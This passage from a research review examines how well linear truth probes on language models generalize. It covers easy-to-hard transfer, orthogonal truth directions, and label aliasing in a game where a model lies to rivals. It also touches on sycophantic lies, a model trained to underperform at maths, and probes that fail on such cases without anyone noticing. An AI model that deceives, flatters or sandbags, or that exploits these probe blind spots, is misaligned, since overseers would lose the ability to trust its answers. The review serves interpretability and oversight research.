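They conclude that the negation failures that Levinstein and Herrmann reported came from weak models, not from the probes. Doing better than chance is a weak standard, but the trend is clear and matches the shell-command results, where the easy-to-hard probe also did much better on the larger model.

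Their probes for Llama 3.1 8B also transferred from simple statements to exam and trivia questions. On the exam questions, they generally did better than probes trained on those questions, which is about the most one could expect from easy-to-hard generalization. On trivia, where about 55% of the model's answers were correct, the probe was a useful filter but still accepted many wrong answers. It accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, compared with only about 20% of the answers it rejected.

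Transfer is much worse when the hard questions take more steps. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations did contain the answer that the first probe did not detect.

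The failure on arithmetic with three operations was different. With one prompt, even a probe trained on that task scored only 0.59, so the model may not have worked out the answer at all. In that case, there was no latent knowledge for any method to find. A low score on hard questions can't by itself show whether a probe failed to generalize or the model lacked the answer. Only the failure on longer lists is evidence against easy-to-hard generalization.

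Training the model itself on easy questions doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked the examples in six datasets by how often thousands of language models answered them correctly. Neither easy nor hard training data gave consistent improvements across the whole range of difficulty.

Smaller changes can also break a probe trained on labels. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), the AUROC of an honesty direction fell from almost 1 in its original setting to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded questions from a held-out set. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes on medical questions still worked when the register changed, but not with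 negation or questions from a different exam.

### Whether there is one truth direction

These failures could mean that models represent truth separately for each task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for different tasks mostly point in nearly unrelated directions in a 7B Qwen model.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that the angle between two probes is a poor guide, because activations hardly vary along most directions. They compare two probes **w**_A and **w**_B using Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

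$$\frac{\mathbf{w}_A^{T}\,\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_A^{T}\,\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_A}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_B^{T}\,\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}}$$

The correlation between the scores that two probes give to the same texts accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, against 56% for the ordinary angle between them. The high figure isn't surprising, since probes whose scores agree will classify texts alike, but it shows that nearly perpendicular probes can still detect the same thing.

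On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, worked well on the other four. They almost completely failed on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In these examples, the model first answered a science question, then switched its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Some of the switches may have been honest deference to an expert. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each of them, so a direction that also works for sycophancy exists, but labels from the other domains weren't enough to find it.

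Training a model as an assistant seems to make probes perform worse on sycophantic answers. Probes trained on facts, logic, definitions and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 on these answers in the pretrained 70B model but only 0.62 in the assistant version. A developer can fix the failure by adding labelled examples of sycophancy, but only after recognising that sycophancy is a problem.

### What correctness labels teach a probe

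When two properties agree on all the labelled examples, the labels can't determine which of them a probe has learned. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this "perfect aliasing" and shows its effects in a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it correctly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

With allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either. With rivals, they are always opposites. The same probe's scores on those conversations therefore satisfy:

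$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1$$

In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to lie to every rival, the probe's AUROC for truth was 0.006. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still readable, though possibly only as a copy of what the prompt had stated. Someone who took the first probe for a truth probe might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth.

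This is a small example of the human simulator problem. The remedy was to train on cases where the truth and the expected answer differ, with somebody supplying the truth. That is easy in a game but impossible for a question that nobody can answer, so a developer has to hope that labelled examples from easier questions teach the probe to distinguish the truth from the expected answer.

Correctness labels might also teach a probe to detect whether the model endorses an answer. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) asked four models of up to 14B parameters to answer maths and film questions, then asked whether they believed their answers. Lu compared correct answers that the model rejected with incorrect ones that it endorsed. A correctness probe should rank the correct answers higher, but when Lu trained a probe on correctness labels in one subject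 and tested it in the other, it ranked the incorrect answer higher in 57% to 87% of comparisons, depending on the model and the subjects.

This is a clear failure if the probe is meant to catch a model's honest mistakes. It is closer to a success if the goal is to find latent knowledge, because the probe seems to follow the model's own assessment even though the labels came from outside. However, the evidence covers only cases where the model was confident, and Lu measured the model's assessment by asking it. A model that told people what they wanted to hear would give the same answers, so the experiment doesn't establish that the probe tracks what the model relies on.

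### Choosing what to work on

For questions that people can't answer, the available options have different weaknesses.

| Option | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Label the hard questions anyway | People willing to judge them | The method learns errors that most people share |
| Train on easy labels | Easy questions that resemble the hard ones where it matters | The method follows a distractor that the easy questions didn't contain |
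| Use no labels | Many hard questions, preferably balanced | The method follows a prominent distractor or a simulated belief |
| Combine easy labels with label-free training | Both kinds of data | A distractor survives because neither part excludes it |

Easy-to-hard probes can fail without anyone noticing, although this risk is often presented as a reason to avoid label-free methods. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using a label-free method to catch AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody could test the method on those cases, so it might seem to work until something went badly wrong. One of Jayabahu's experiments shows how the same thing can happen with labelled probes. Two of them got every held-out ally conversation right, but on the rival conversations one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. A developer who could check only the ally conversations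 would have had no reason to prefer either probe.

Testing against labels can reveal failures in a method trained without labels just as well as in one trained with them. The risk of unseen failure is therefore a reason against relying on either kind of method where no test is possible, but it isn't a reason to prefer training with labels.

With labels, researchers who know about a distractor can build easy questions in which it varies independently of the truth, for example by including a professor who is often wrong. No label-free method can match this advantage, and the joint training by Ying and colleagues suggests that the approach can work. This is a good reason to put more effort into designing easy questions than into new consistency conditions, at least for distractors that people can anticipate.

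The case for labelling hard questions directly is weaker, because shared misconceptions don't average out over many examples as random mistakes largely do. In the author-gender experiment, training on the human annotators' judgements would have meant using worse labels than the model's own.

Label-free methods could also serve as one check among several. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of false statements. If their errors are independent, only 4% of false statements get past both, but if both follow the same distractor, 20% still do, and the detectors' agreement is falsely reassuring. The results on LIAR and Civil Comments are discouraging because methods with and without labels mostly made the same kind of mistake. A disagreement between them would still be worth investigating.

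Any such combination should include the simplest check, which is asking the model to judge its own response. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that this was a strong way to detect a censored model's false answers, and that probes are a faster alternative that use less compute.

Canavan's study directly compares label-free and easy-to-hard methods only on models from 2024 with at most 70B parameters. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested labelled probes on more recent open models, including Kimi K3, Nemotron-3 and several sizes of Qwen3.5. On politically motivated falsehoods, all four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. But their AUROC was only 0.63 on a model trained to underperform deliberately at maths.

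Researchers could label those falsehoods because they knew the facts, so the results concern lies that people can check. They don't show whether a probe trained on such lies would recognise a false answer to a question that only the model can answer. Larger models may represent truth more consistently, as the results on negation suggest, but they may also represent other people's opinions more clearly. Repeating Canavan's tests on current models, with easy questions chosen to include the relevant distractors, would show which effect is stronger.
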